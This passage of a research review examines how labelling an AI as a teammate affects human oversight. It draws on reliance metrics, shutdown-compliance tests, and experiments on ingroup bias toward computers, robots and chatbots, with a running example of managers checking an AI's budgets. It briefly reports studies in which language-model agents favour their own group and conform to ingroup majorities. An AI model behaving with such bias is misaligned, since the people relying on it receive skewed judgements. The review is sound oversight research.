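*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures from Schemmer and colleagues that capture the difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person stays right, out of those where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Cara scores 0.8 on both measures, and Dev scores 0.5.

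One change to a system can move these measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, but their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. A teammate label could have the same mixed effect, and researchers who measured only the switching rate would miss it.

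Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied 240 people who judged used-car prices with help from an AI. The AI combined an assessment of photographs with an assessment of the car's specifications, and some participants could see whether the two agreed. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. People who saw agreement still followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Experiments on group labels also need to keep the AI's accuracy the same across labels.

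Team accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, can also be a misleading measure of oversight. Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right on 48 questions, only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. A cautious person who accepts the AI's answer on 16 of the 32 questions where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer on all 12 where only they are right, gets 48 + 16 + 12 = 76 right. A compliant person who accepts the AI's answer on 24 of those 32 questions, but keeps their own on only 4 of the 12, also gets 48 + 24 + 4 = 76. Someone who accepted every AI answer unread would get 80. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which gives the formula behind this calculation, likewise finds that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate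 than the person.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people answered questions on which an AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The help mostly led people to accept correct answers, and there was little sign that it helped them catch wrong ones.

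All the switching measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Oversight may be weakest in these cases. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

Researchers can measure calibration by comparing different kinds of work. If ALEX-3 is right on 95% of salary lines and 60% of travel lines, a researcher can plot how often a manager accepts each kind of line against how often ALEX-3 gets it right. Even if the two rates match, the manager may be accepting the wrong lines. A manager who accepts 60% of the travel lines at random makes the right decision on only 52% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by relying too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell cases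 apart.

Chatbots make most of these measures harder to use. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice, and that an answer can be partly right. They suggest measuring how much users change the AI's text, tracking whether they click on sources, and plotting calibration curves from studies with planted errors. Planted errors also work well when a manager reviews drafts such as ALEX-3's, because the manager has no initial answer to switch from.

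### Inspection time, escalation, responsibility and shutdown

Researchers can observe monitoring more directly by logging how long people keep a document open or by tracking their eyes. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* reports that few findings link trust to attention, although earlier work by the same researchers suggested that people who trust automation more may look at it less. Longer inspection isn't necessarily better, because a person may be reading slowly, confused or distracted. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because someone who sends the AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest.

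Researchers can learn from managers' decisions to escalate only if escalating has a possible downside for the manager. When Wiles and colleagues let managers request an additional review without penalty, 98% of the comparison group did so, and the choice could hardly separate careful managers from careless ones. In another version, managers were rewarded for escalating if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalized if they had caught most of them, and only about 45% escalated. Under these rules, a manager who has reviewed badly is right to escalate, so researchers have to compare each choice with that manager's recall, the share of errors the manager caught.

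To measure responsibility, Wiles and colleagues asked managers to divide 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system. Because the total is fixed, a manager who gives the AI more points has to give fewer to the people, even if the manager feels as responsible as before. The points also reflect the manager's opinion, or subjective responsibility. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes this from measured responsibility, which its model calculates with signal detection theory. A manager who approves whatever ALEX-3 produces may feel fully responsible but contribute nothing to the result.

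An experimenter can test whether people will stop an AI by telling them to switch it off and recording whether they comply, how long they wait and whether they object. A long delay may be a sign of attachment to the AI, but people also hesitate when an instruction surprises them or they suspect a trick. Quick compliance may only show obedience to the experimenter. Overseers at work may have to stop a system without being told to, so a more realistic test would give the system a fault and record whether participants stop it on their own.

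### How researchers put an AI in a group

The simplest way to put a participant and a computer in the same group is to give them labels of the same colour, such as blue, and call them the blue team. A colour implies nothing about competence, so any effect is easier to attribute to group membership, but people may not care about such a group. Cover stories, such as the one that gave a robot the participant's own nationality, use groups that people do care about. However, these groups also come with beliefs, such as which countries make good robots.

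Shared pay creates interdependence, which may produce team feeling but also gives people a reason to watch for errors, so researchers need to vary pay separately from the group label. Job titles are the most realistic method, but they change the most things at once. Wiles and colleagues told managers in the "AI tool" group that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the budgets with it. Managers in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the budgets and had been on their team for six months. The second group may have checked less because ALEX-3 seemed more established and so more competent, or because someone else had apparently done the drafting. Either could happen without managers seeing ALEX-3 as "one of us".

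A manipulation check tests whether participants took in what the researchers meant to vary. Wiles and colleagues asked managers to identify who had written the drafts, and 78% of the "AI tool" group answered correctly. A correct answer shows that a manager remembered the label, but not that the manager felt part of a team with ALEX-3. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested perception directly by comparing how supportive participants found AI teammates that were designed to be either supportive or contrarian. It also used d′ to measure how well participants could tell AI teammates from human ones, because someone who mistakes an AI for a person isn't reacting to it as a machine teammate.

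Excluding people who fail a check can bias the results. Managers in the "AI employee" group were more likely to name the author correctly, so exclusions would remove more people from the tool group and could leave it with unusually attentive managers. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all participants in the analysis, in the groups they were assigned to.

### Common threats to validity

In some experiments a hidden person operates the robot (the "Wizard of Oz" method), and in others the AI's answers are scripted. About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers decide when the AI will be wrong. But an operator who knows which experimental group a participant is in may treat that person differently, and a robot controlled by a person may seem more capable than an autonomous one.

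Many participants are students or online crowd workers with no job or reputation at stake, and participants were novices at the task in 20 of the 22 reviewed studies. Online participants can also ask a chatbot to do the checking. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a flawed draft and its source, it corrected every error in all 10 runs of one test. An unsupervised participant's score may therefore reflect the chatbot's ability rather than their own.

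Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone just told that a robot is their teammate may rate it warmly because that seems polite. Paying people for accurate work gives them a reason not to play along, and showing each person only one label makes the hypothesis harder to guess.

Subgroup findings need particular caution. With ten independent subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Wiles and colleagues found no significant effect on their main outcomes across all 813 managers. They found one only among managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts. They had a theoretical reason to look at that subgroup and didn't find the same pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size. But managers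 were not randomly assigned to employers, so some other feature of these organisations could be responsible. If the subgroup made up 23% of the final sample, as it did of the original survey, only about 60 of its members saw each label.

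## Experiments on forming groups with computers and robots

The label "your AI employee" can work through group feeling only if the manager accepts ALEX-3 as a member of the group. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people accept machines as group members and what leads them to do so. They have measured acceptance through ratings, gifts, bursts of noise and changes of mind. They did not measure error detection, so the experiments are evidence about whether people see a machine as "one of us", but not about how well they oversee it.

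### A team name or a shared evaluation

Members of a team usually have a shared name and a shared result. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested the effects of each separately. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items by importance for survival in the desert. Each student then discussed the items one by one with a computer and ranked them again.

The experimenters told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each half, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. The computer gave everyone the same comments. A fixed rule generated its ranking from the student's own, so an item the student had put second might come fifth, and every student faced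 the same amount of disagreement. The experimenters also explained that the computer might lack some of the information it needed, so that students would feel free to ignore it.

The table gives an F value for each measure. The F value compares the differences between groups with the variation among people within each group. Chance alone produces values around 1, and in an experiment of this size a value above about 4 is statistically significant.

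| Measure | Team name | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.88 | 12.46 |
| Similarity to the computer | 0.02 | 10.64 |
| Cooperation | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Openness to influence | 0.02 | 14.34 |
| Quality of the computer's information | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Friendliness of the information | 0.62 | 4.92 |
| Conformity to the computer's ranking | 0.23 | 10.80 |

Sharing an evaluation changed every measure, but the team name had no effect. Conformity is the most informative measure because students had to change an answer, not just describe a feeling. The effect on conformity was large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The other measures are weaker evidence because someone who has just heard that they will share an evaluation is likely to agree that they are "working together", and because the cooperation and openness scales share two questions.

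Even the conformity result may not come from team feeling, since a student who expects to be judged together with a computer has a practical reason to bring the two rankings closer. Nass and colleagues also measured how far students moved towards the computer's ranking, not whether their answers improved. That ranking was only a reshuffled version of the student's own, so there was no particular reason to expect that following it would help. The researchers concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in one with a person, but their experiment included no human partners, so they relied on earlier studies for the comparison.

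### Can a name work without a shared result?

Nass and colleagues suggested that a team name works only when it can lead people to feel that their results depend on each other. The name "blue team" could not do this in their experiment because students already knew whether their evaluation would be separate or shared.

They rejected the simpler explanation that the experiment was too small, because every F value for the team name was below 1. That argument isn't conclusive. With 28 students on each side, the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. If the true effect were that large, a single F value would still fall below 1 about one time in five. Seven low values are stronger evidence than one, but the measures overlap, and a moderate effect of the name remains possible.

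A direct test of the explanation would include people who are told they are on the blue team but nothing about evaluation. If team names work by suggesting a shared result, these people should conform more than people without a team name. Nass and colleagues had no such group, but experiments with robots come close to this test.

Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2011), in *Minimal group*, told 45 people that the small humanoid robot NAO belonged either to their own group or to another. People who shared a group with NAO rated it more positively and as more humanlike, and were more willing to interact with robots in general. Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, describes an experiment in which 78 German students saw identical pictures of a robot. Some were told it was called Armin and had a German developer, and others that it was called Arman and was developed at a Turkish university.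 The students who saw Armin rated the robot as warmer and better designed, saw more of a mind in it, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it. Beliefs about German engineering may explain some of this difference, since the robot's stated origin changed along with its name. Jarrett also pointed out that the researchers hadn't measured the students' prejudice against Turkish people, so they couldn't tell whether students without any would have responded the same way.

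These results count against the strictest version of the explanation, because group membership changed how people saw a robot even though they weren't evaluated together with it. They don't show that group membership would change whether people act on a machine's advice. People can rate a robot as warm without giving anything up, whereas the students in the desert task had to give up an answer they had already chosen. A label may be enough to make people feel goodwill toward a machine, but whether they defer to it may depend more on having something at stake together.

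If so, whether the company calls ALEX-3 an employee or a tool matters less than it first appears, because a manager who has to present ALEX-3's budget depends on its work either way. Nass and colleagues made the same point about computer users in general, and suggested that designers could make people feel like part of a team with a computer just by reminding them that they depend on it.

### Computers as outsiders to the human group

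A machine can belong to a person's team but not to the larger group of human beings. *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014) reports experiments on how these memberships combine. In the first experiment, 47 online participants each received 20 lottery tickets and decided how many to give to another player, who had to accept whatever they were given. Participants gave 32.6% of the tickets when they believed the other player was human, and 15.4% when they believed it was a computer program.

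De Melo and colleagues interpreted the gap as favouritism towards humans, but part of it has a more practical explanation. Participants knew that nobody would receive the prize if a computer's ticket won, so giving a ticket to a computer helped no one. It is surprising that people gave computers as many tickets as they did.

The second experiment used the same game with 184 people at a business school, and gave each player a face of the participant's own ethnicity or of a different one. Participants gave 23.3% of their tickets to players of their own ethnicity and 12.8% to others. They gave 20.6% to human players and 15.4% to computer players, a difference about half as large. There was no sign that the two effects depended on each other, so a face of the participant's own ethnicity increased giving to computers about as much as it increased giving to people. As with Armin, though, the group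 that participants shared with the computer was an ordinary human one.

The third experiment added shared payoffs. Each participant joined one of two groups of three and received 30 tickets to divide among three accounts. Tickets in a private account returned to the participant at their original value. The experimenters multiplied tickets in the group account by 2.5 and split them among the group's three members, and multiplied tickets in a common account by 4 and split them among all six players. De Melo and colleagues measured ingroup favouritism as the share of tickets in the group account minus the share in the common account. The table gives the results in percentage points.

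| | Other group human | Other group computers |
|---|---|---|
| Own teammates human | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Own teammates computers | 0.7 | 14.3 |

People with computer teammates favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of computers, but not when it was made up of humans. De Melo and colleagues concluded that shared payoffs can lead people to treat computers as part of their ingroup, and that loyalty to the team and loyalty to humanity had cancelled out when the other group was human.

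The other results fit that account less well. Favouritism among people with human teammates and computer opponents was 7.8 points, less than when everyone was human. The researchers had predicted it would be greatest in this group, as it should have been if the two loyalties simply added together. Self-interest could also explain much of the favouritism, because each ticket in the group account returned 0.83 of a ticket to the participant (2.5 ÷ 3), compared with 0.67 from the common account (4 ÷ 6). The paper reports 116 participants, but its statistical tests imply 122.

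In a final experiment with 47 people, all the teammates were computers with faces of the participant's own ethnicity. Participants favoured these teammates over human opponents of a different ethnicity, but not over human opponents of the same ethnicity. The researchers tested whether each result differed from zero, but not whether the two results differed from each other, so this is weak evidence that shared ethnicity affected whom participants favoured.

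### Robots on a team with people

Fraune tested the same conflict of loyalties with robots that people met face to face. In the 2020 experiment, 81 students came to the laboratory four at a time and formed two teams, each with two people and two robots. The people and robots all wore red or blue armbands. Some students met humanoid NAOs that greeted them in English, and others met disc-shaped iRobots that beeped.

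The teams competed to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches. The experimenter told the students that the computer averaged their team's guesses and that the closer team won the round. A member of the winning team then assigned a blast of noise to each of the eight players. The volumes ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of 5, and each player had to get a different one, so sparing one player meant giving a louder blast to another. In fact, each student played alone against simulated results, assigned the noise four times, and never heard anything above 100 decibels.

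Students gave their own team softer blasts than the other team (F = 113.06) and gave humans softer blasts than robots (F = 17.46). Team membership mattered more than being human, since students gave robots on their own team softer blasts than humans on the other team (F = 24.33). This held for both the beeping discs and the talking humanoids. Fraune had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with robots that were less than a foot tall and shaped like upside-down cups.

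Students still made distinctions within their own team. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. Agency means the capacity to think and plan, and a rating of 4 on that scale stood for an average human.

| | Felt like a group with them | Liked them | Agency | Believed the noise hurt them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own team, humans | 5.41 | 6.20 | 5.72 | 3.53 |
| Own team, robots | 4.49 | 5.64 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
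| Other team, humans | 3.73 | 5.57 | 5.54 | 3.25 |
| Other team, robots | 3.59 | 5.32 | 4.36 | 3.73 |

Students treated robot teammates less like members of the group than human teammates, but more so than human opponents. They liked them about as much as they liked their human opponents, but subjected the robots to less noise. They also attributed much less agency to the robots than to those opponents, as the article's averages clearly show, although its text states the opposite. This is good evidence that people can treat a robot as one of the team without anthropomorphizing it.

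These results are not strong enough to conclude that people will hurt humans to protect robots. On average, the students rated their belief that the noise hurt anyone below the middle of the scale, even though they had a chart that marked 120 decibels as the threshold of pain. They also had to give each player a different volume, so a student with only a slight preference for teammates would give them the softest blasts every time. The volumes therefore show how students ranked the players better than how much they cared.

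The design can't separate the effect of a team name from that of a shared result, since robot teammates had both, as well as common opponents. Results may have mattered, since students who found the robots on their team more useful gave them softer blasts (a correlation of −0.33). The link between feeling like a group with the robots and giving them softer blasts was slightly weaker (−0.26). But Fraune never showed students how any individual player had guessed, so they came to favour their robots without evidence that the robots were good at the task, and had no robot's work to check.

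Adding a machine can also change the group it joins. *Our Robots, Our Team* studied teams formed minutes before the game, whereas *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) found that robot co-workers weakened people's identification with their work team. A department might accept ALEX-3 but feel less like a team afterwards.

### Newer experiments with AI agents and language models

Recent experiments have replaced the robot or desktop computer with an AI agent. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) adapted Tajfel's payment choices for 500 online participants. Each participant saw clouds of dots for a second and a half and judged whether there were more or fewer than a given number. The true number was always the one given, so neither answer was right. Participants then decided how many points to give another player if that player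 had agreed with them, and how many if the player had disagreed. Half believed the player was a person, and half believed it was an AI agent.

In a study by Zhuang and colleagues, people favoured a player that agreed with them over one that disagreed, even though no one was assigned to a group. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 12 (the strongest possible), the averages for the AI ranged from 1.26 to 3.46 across three kinds of choice. Discrimination against an AI and against a person differed by only 0.05 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.61), although the researchers had predicted more against the AI. Participants' trust in AI did not predict their choices.

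This doesn't contradict the finding that people give computers fewer lottery tickets. Zhuang and colleagues compared the points given to an agreeing AI with those given to a disagreeing one, and that gap could stay the same even if AIs received less than people overall. They also suggested that participants knew too little about the player for its identity to matter much. The result is still a concern for oversight, because an AI's disagreement with its overseer is sometimes the best sign that one of them has made a mistake.

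The participants lost nothing by giving away points, which may have made favouritism easy. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) identifies this problem in experiments where language models are the players. When the models divided ten points between two others and kept none, they strongly favoured their own group, and the paper attributes most of the effect to the fact that they gave up nothing by doing so. Those results aren't evidence about people, but the boys in Tajfel's experiments also gave up nothing by favouring their own group.

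The same caution applies to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), in which language models were more likely to go along with a majority from their own group. Their conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, compared with 32% to 58% in an experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues (1990). That experiment shows that group membership can strongly affect whom people follow, at least when everyone involved is human.

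*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people talked with language models, with 100 participants in each. The researchers prompted the models to sound anxious or calm, extroverted or introverted, and finally to mirror or invert the participant's own personality. People felt more affiliation with a model that shared their traits, although they knew it was artificial. This suggests that shared traits might bring a machine closer to the ingroup. A company could therefore produce some fellow feeling by having its system imitate each user, without calling it a teammate.

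*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) studied 492 people in a text-based exchange designed to build closeness quickly. The replies came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers varied whether participants believed they were talking to a person or a model. In emotional conversations, the model created more closeness than the human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human.

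Neither study varied the team name and the shared result independently, so both leave open whether the main finding of Nass and colleagues holds for language models. It may not hold even for desktop computers, which Nass and colleagues used. Heyselaar (2023) argues in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that the "computers are social actors" thesis is no longer true of these machines. Drawing on that work, Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, experiments on today's AI agents could also become outdated as people get used to the agents.

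### Trust may come before group membership

Oberhofer (2025), in *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, found signs that people trust a robot before they see it as part of their group. In a laboratory experiment with 18 teams of three people and one social robot, people who trusted their group also tended to trust the robot. Those who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which made them more likely to see it as part of the ingroup. Most explanations of why a teammate label might weaken oversight instead assume that people first see the AI as one of the group, then trust it, and then check it less.

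If trust comes first, a manager may call ALEX-3 "one of us" because its budgets have usually been right. The manager would probably check less too, but group feeling wouldn't be the cause, and checking less might even be reasonable. If a survey found that people who think of their AI as a teammate check it less, we couldn't tell from that whether trust or group feeling was the cause. Putting an untested system on a firm's organisation chart might also have little effect until the system had earned some trust.

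The evidence for this order is weak. The 18 teams included 54 people, but teammates influence one another's answers. If teammates' ratings correlated at 0.3, the 54 would provide about as much information as 34 people tested separately (54 ÷ 1.6). And when trust and group feeling rise together, a statistical model that puts trust first may fit the data about as well as one that puts it second.

*Trusting Robots in Teams* (2019), an earlier experiment with 54 teams, gives stronger evidence for the usual order, in which identification leads to trust. The researchers separately varied whether people identified with their robots and whether they identified with their team, so trust can't have caused the identification. Identifying with the robots increased trust in them, while identifying with the team increased trust in human teammates. Teams that trusted their robots more also performed better,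 although good performance doesn't show that anyone was checking the robots' work.

People may trust a robot because it performs well, come to see it as a member of the team as a result, and then trust it more because it is a member. To separate these steps, researchers would have to vary the robot's performance record and its group label independently, and ask participants about trust and membership several times.

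## Experiments on following advice from a machine in one's own group

People can accept a machine as a teammate and still ignore its advice. To learn whether group membership affects reliance, researchers therefore have to offer people advice from ingroup and outgroup machines and record how often they follow it.

A group label could change the level of reliance, its calibration, or both. Suppose a manager follows ALEX-3's advice 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If a teammate label raised these figures to 80% and 40%, the manager would rely on ALEX-3 more but would be no worse at telling good advice from bad. If the label raised only the figure for wrong advice, to 50%, calibration would worsen, because the gap between the two figures would shrink from 40 points to 20. Few experiments on group membership have recorded reliance on right and wrong advice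 separately, so few could detect a change in calibration.

### A shell game with two robots

Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, had first-year psychology students play a video version of the shell game with two small humanoid robots. A circle disappeared under one of three cups, the cups moved for four seconds, and the student said which cup hid the circle. The robots then agreed or gave a different answer, and the student made a final choice. The researchers counted how often students switched to a robot's answer.

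The robots looked identical, so the researchers used a cover story to place one in the student's group. They said that "Psyc Bot" used an algorithm from cognitive psychologists at the student's own university, and that "Eng Bot" used one from engineers at the University of Cape Town. In fact, a hidden operator controlled both. The story may also have suggested that Psyc Bot was better at the game, because its makers had supposedly used knowledge of how vision works. The researchers didn't check whether students felt attached to their university or discipline.

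In the first experiment, 18 students played 40 rounds each, and they clearly preferred Psyc Bot. Fifteen picked it for a further task, and students chose it to restart the game 33 out of 45 times. They also placed their chairs 14 cm closer to it, although that difference is significant only on a one-sided test. But they did not take its advice significantly more often than Eng Bot's (F(1,17) = 0.17, p = .69).

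An experiment with 18 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so group may have had a smaller effect. The 16 rounds per student in which the student and the two robots all picked different cups are stronger evidence. A student with doubts could easily have sided with Psyc Bot, but nobody switched to either robot's answer in any of these 288 rounds.

When the two robots agreed with each other but not with the student, the student switched 54% of the time, compared with 22% for either robot alone. The researchers had not planned to study this majority effect, but it was far larger than any effect of group.

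### When the ingroup robot is less accurate

In the second experiment, with 72 students, one robot was right in 90% of rounds and the other in 70%. Students now played with one robot at a time, so the robots couldn't outvote them. The researchers also gave one robot a warm posture and the other a cold one, but found no effect of warmth.

Steain and colleagues found a significant interaction between group and accuracy in how often students followed the robots (F(1,68) = 9.28, p = .003). Students followed an inaccurate Eng Bot less than an accurate one (F(1,68) = 4.95, p = .029), but accuracy did not significantly affect how often they followed Psyc Bot. However, the researchers report that students rated an inaccurate ingroup robot (Psyc Bot) as less intelligent and less trustworthy than an inaccurate outgroup robot (Eng Bot), and kept farther away from it. They interpret this as a black sheep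 effect.

If this split between judgement and behaviour is real, managers could complain about ALEX-3 in every staff survey and still approve its figures. A firm that relied on the survey to find out whether they were still checking would be misled. People would also calibrate their reliance less well inside the group than outside it, because they would adjust it to an outsider's accuracy but not to a teammate's.

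The paper's summary states that students rated an inaccurate ingroup robot worse than an outgroup one and trusted it less often. The test of whose advice students followed doesn't support the claim about trust, and according to the results section, the predicted black sheep effect did not appear in that test.

A more serious problem is that every student met one accurate and one inaccurate robot, so an inaccurate Psyc Bot always came with an accurate Eng Bot. If students followed any accurate robot 40% of the time and any inaccurate one 30%, whatever its group, those with an accurate Psyc Bot would follow it 10 percentage points more often than Eng Bot, and those with an inaccurate Psyc Bot would follow it 10 points less often. This would appear in the analysis as an interaction between group and accuracy, even though group had no effect. The claim that accuracy mattered only for the outgroup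 robot therefore depends on one difference being significant and another not, which doesn't show that the two differ.

The distances have the same weakness. Students with an inaccurate Psyc Bot sat 151 cm from it and 134 cm from Eng Bot, but Eng Bot was the accurate robot in their sessions. The overall averages imply that the remaining students sat about 147 cm from an accurate Psyc Bot and 144 cm from an inaccurate Eng Bot. So students sat slightly farther from the ingroup robot even when it was the better player, which the black sheep effect doesn't predict. Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent. For example, the paper lists 18 men and 62 women among its 72 students.

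Students had no direct way to see how accurate a robot was, because they saw only their total score, halfway through and at the end, and never learned which answers were right. They could notice that the less accurate robot disagreed with them more often, and Steain and colleagues acknowledge that students may have reacted to this disagreement rather than to the robot's incompetence. By contrast, a manager who finds a wrong total in ALEX-3's budget has direct evidence of an error.

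### When several machines agree

Later experiments support the majority effect, although they didn't vary group membership. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

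The table shows how often people who saw three AIs gave up their own answer when most of the AIs disagreed with them. The figures for wrong advice are calculated from how often people kept a correct answer.

| Prediction | All three agreed: right advice | All three agreed: wrong advice | Two of three agreed: right advice | Two of three agreed: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
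| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Wanting a second date | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people rely on the advice much more, but they were poor at telling right advice from wrong whether or not the panel was unanimous. In the reoffending and dating tasks, they abandoned their own answer slightly more often when a unanimous panel was wrong than when it was right.

Following a unanimous panel can still be sensible. Suppose two robots in the shell game are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When they agree on one of the three cups, they are right about 92% of the time, leaving aside the student's own answer. If they run the same software and always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. The cover story gave Psyc Bot and Eng Bot different algorithms, so students had some reason to give extra weight to their agreement. A manager has much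 less reason to do so when two AI agents run on the same underlying model.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern among teams answering questions with help from AI. Wrong advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, but in more than 10% when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Teams also missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI confirmed their wrong answer, compared with 3.9% overall.

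Steain and colleagues cite an experiment in which unanimous robots didn't sway people's judgements of the length of lines. People can usually see which line is longer, whereas the fast-moving cups left students unsure. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to follow a machine majority when they find the work hard to check. Tsuchiya and Baba report that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while presenting the AIs as more humanlike did not raise it on average.

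### Shared colours and trust games

In *Persuasive computing*, Xu and Lombard (2017) asked 72 students to discuss three dilemmas with three computer programs. One dilemma was whether a talented pianist should go to medical school or a conservatory. Each student picked a colour, and the programs then took either the same colour, which put them in the student's group, or three different ones. The researchers told some students that they would share an evaluation with the programs, and others that they would receive their own. The programs always argued for the option the student had not chosen, and the student then answered again.

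Students whose programs shared their colour identified more with the group, averaging 4.68 on a seven-point scale against 3.99, a difference of almost 0.6 standard deviations. Sharing an evaluation made no difference. Nass and colleagues had found that with a single computer, a shared evaluation mattered and a team name didn't. Xu and Lombard suggest that the larger group made students less committed to a shared result, or that the colours distracted them from the instructions about evaluation. Programs that shared the student's colour also matched one another, so they may have looked more like a group regardless of the student's own colour.

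The evidence on conformity is weaker. Students who identified more with the programs moved their answers further towards the programs' answers, but the researchers didn't assign students to feel more or less identified, and they don't report a direct test of whether a shared colour increased conformity. Their measure of conformity was also unreliable (an alpha of .22, where researchers usually want at least .7), so a student who conformed on one dilemma was little more likely to conform on another. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether conforming was a mistake.

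In a trust game, one player usually sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return, so the sender can lose money by trusting the recipient. Sun, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, used a trust game in two preregistered studies of 160 people each, one in a laboratory in China and one online in the United States. In both, people trusted ingroup AI agents more than outgroup ones, and humanlike agents more than others. The abstract reports statistically significant differences but no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether the differences would matter in practice.

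In the second study, emotional connection appeared to explain part of the trust. That makes sense in a trust game, where the sender depends on the other player's goodwill, but goodwill matters less to someone checking a budget. The game also has no right or wrong advice, so Sun and colleagues show how much people trusted but not how well calibrated that trust was.

### Machines with a nationality, a race or a political side

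In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told some of their 403 US participants that a chatbot was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both groups were using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Before the debate, participants told the chatbot was Chinese trusted its goodwill and integrity less than those told it was American (by 0.26 standard deviations), but the two groups trusted its competence equally.

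Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and its nationality made no significant difference. The researchers could rule out a difference as large as 0.28 standard deviations. They excluded people who couldn't remember the model's name or country, so inattention to the label is unlikely to explain this result. As with Psyc Bot, group membership changed how people felt about the machine but had no detectable effect on how far they followed its advice.

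A political label had a larger effect when it came with a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

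Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Warned participants also wrote and argued more. The chatbot was defending the expert consensus, so this resistance was under-reliance, though an observer could easily mistake it for vigilance. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a chatbot that defended a falsehood, where the same resistance would have helped.

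A message about bias in no particular direction had less effect than the warning, so the warning didn't work merely by mentioning bias. It gave people a reason to doubt what the chatbot told them, whereas the Chinese label in the experiment by Liu and colleagues only named a country. This may explain why the warning reduced persuasion and the label didn't, although the experiments also differed in their topics and in whether experts agreed with the AI.

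*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) provides evidence on how people respond to wrong advice. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, asked a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot to check them, and rated them again. The chatbots searched different news outlets and usually, but not always, reached the right verdict. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale, listing the first experiment's result before the second's.

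| Headline | Chatbot's verdict was right | Chatbot's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 |
| False | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 |

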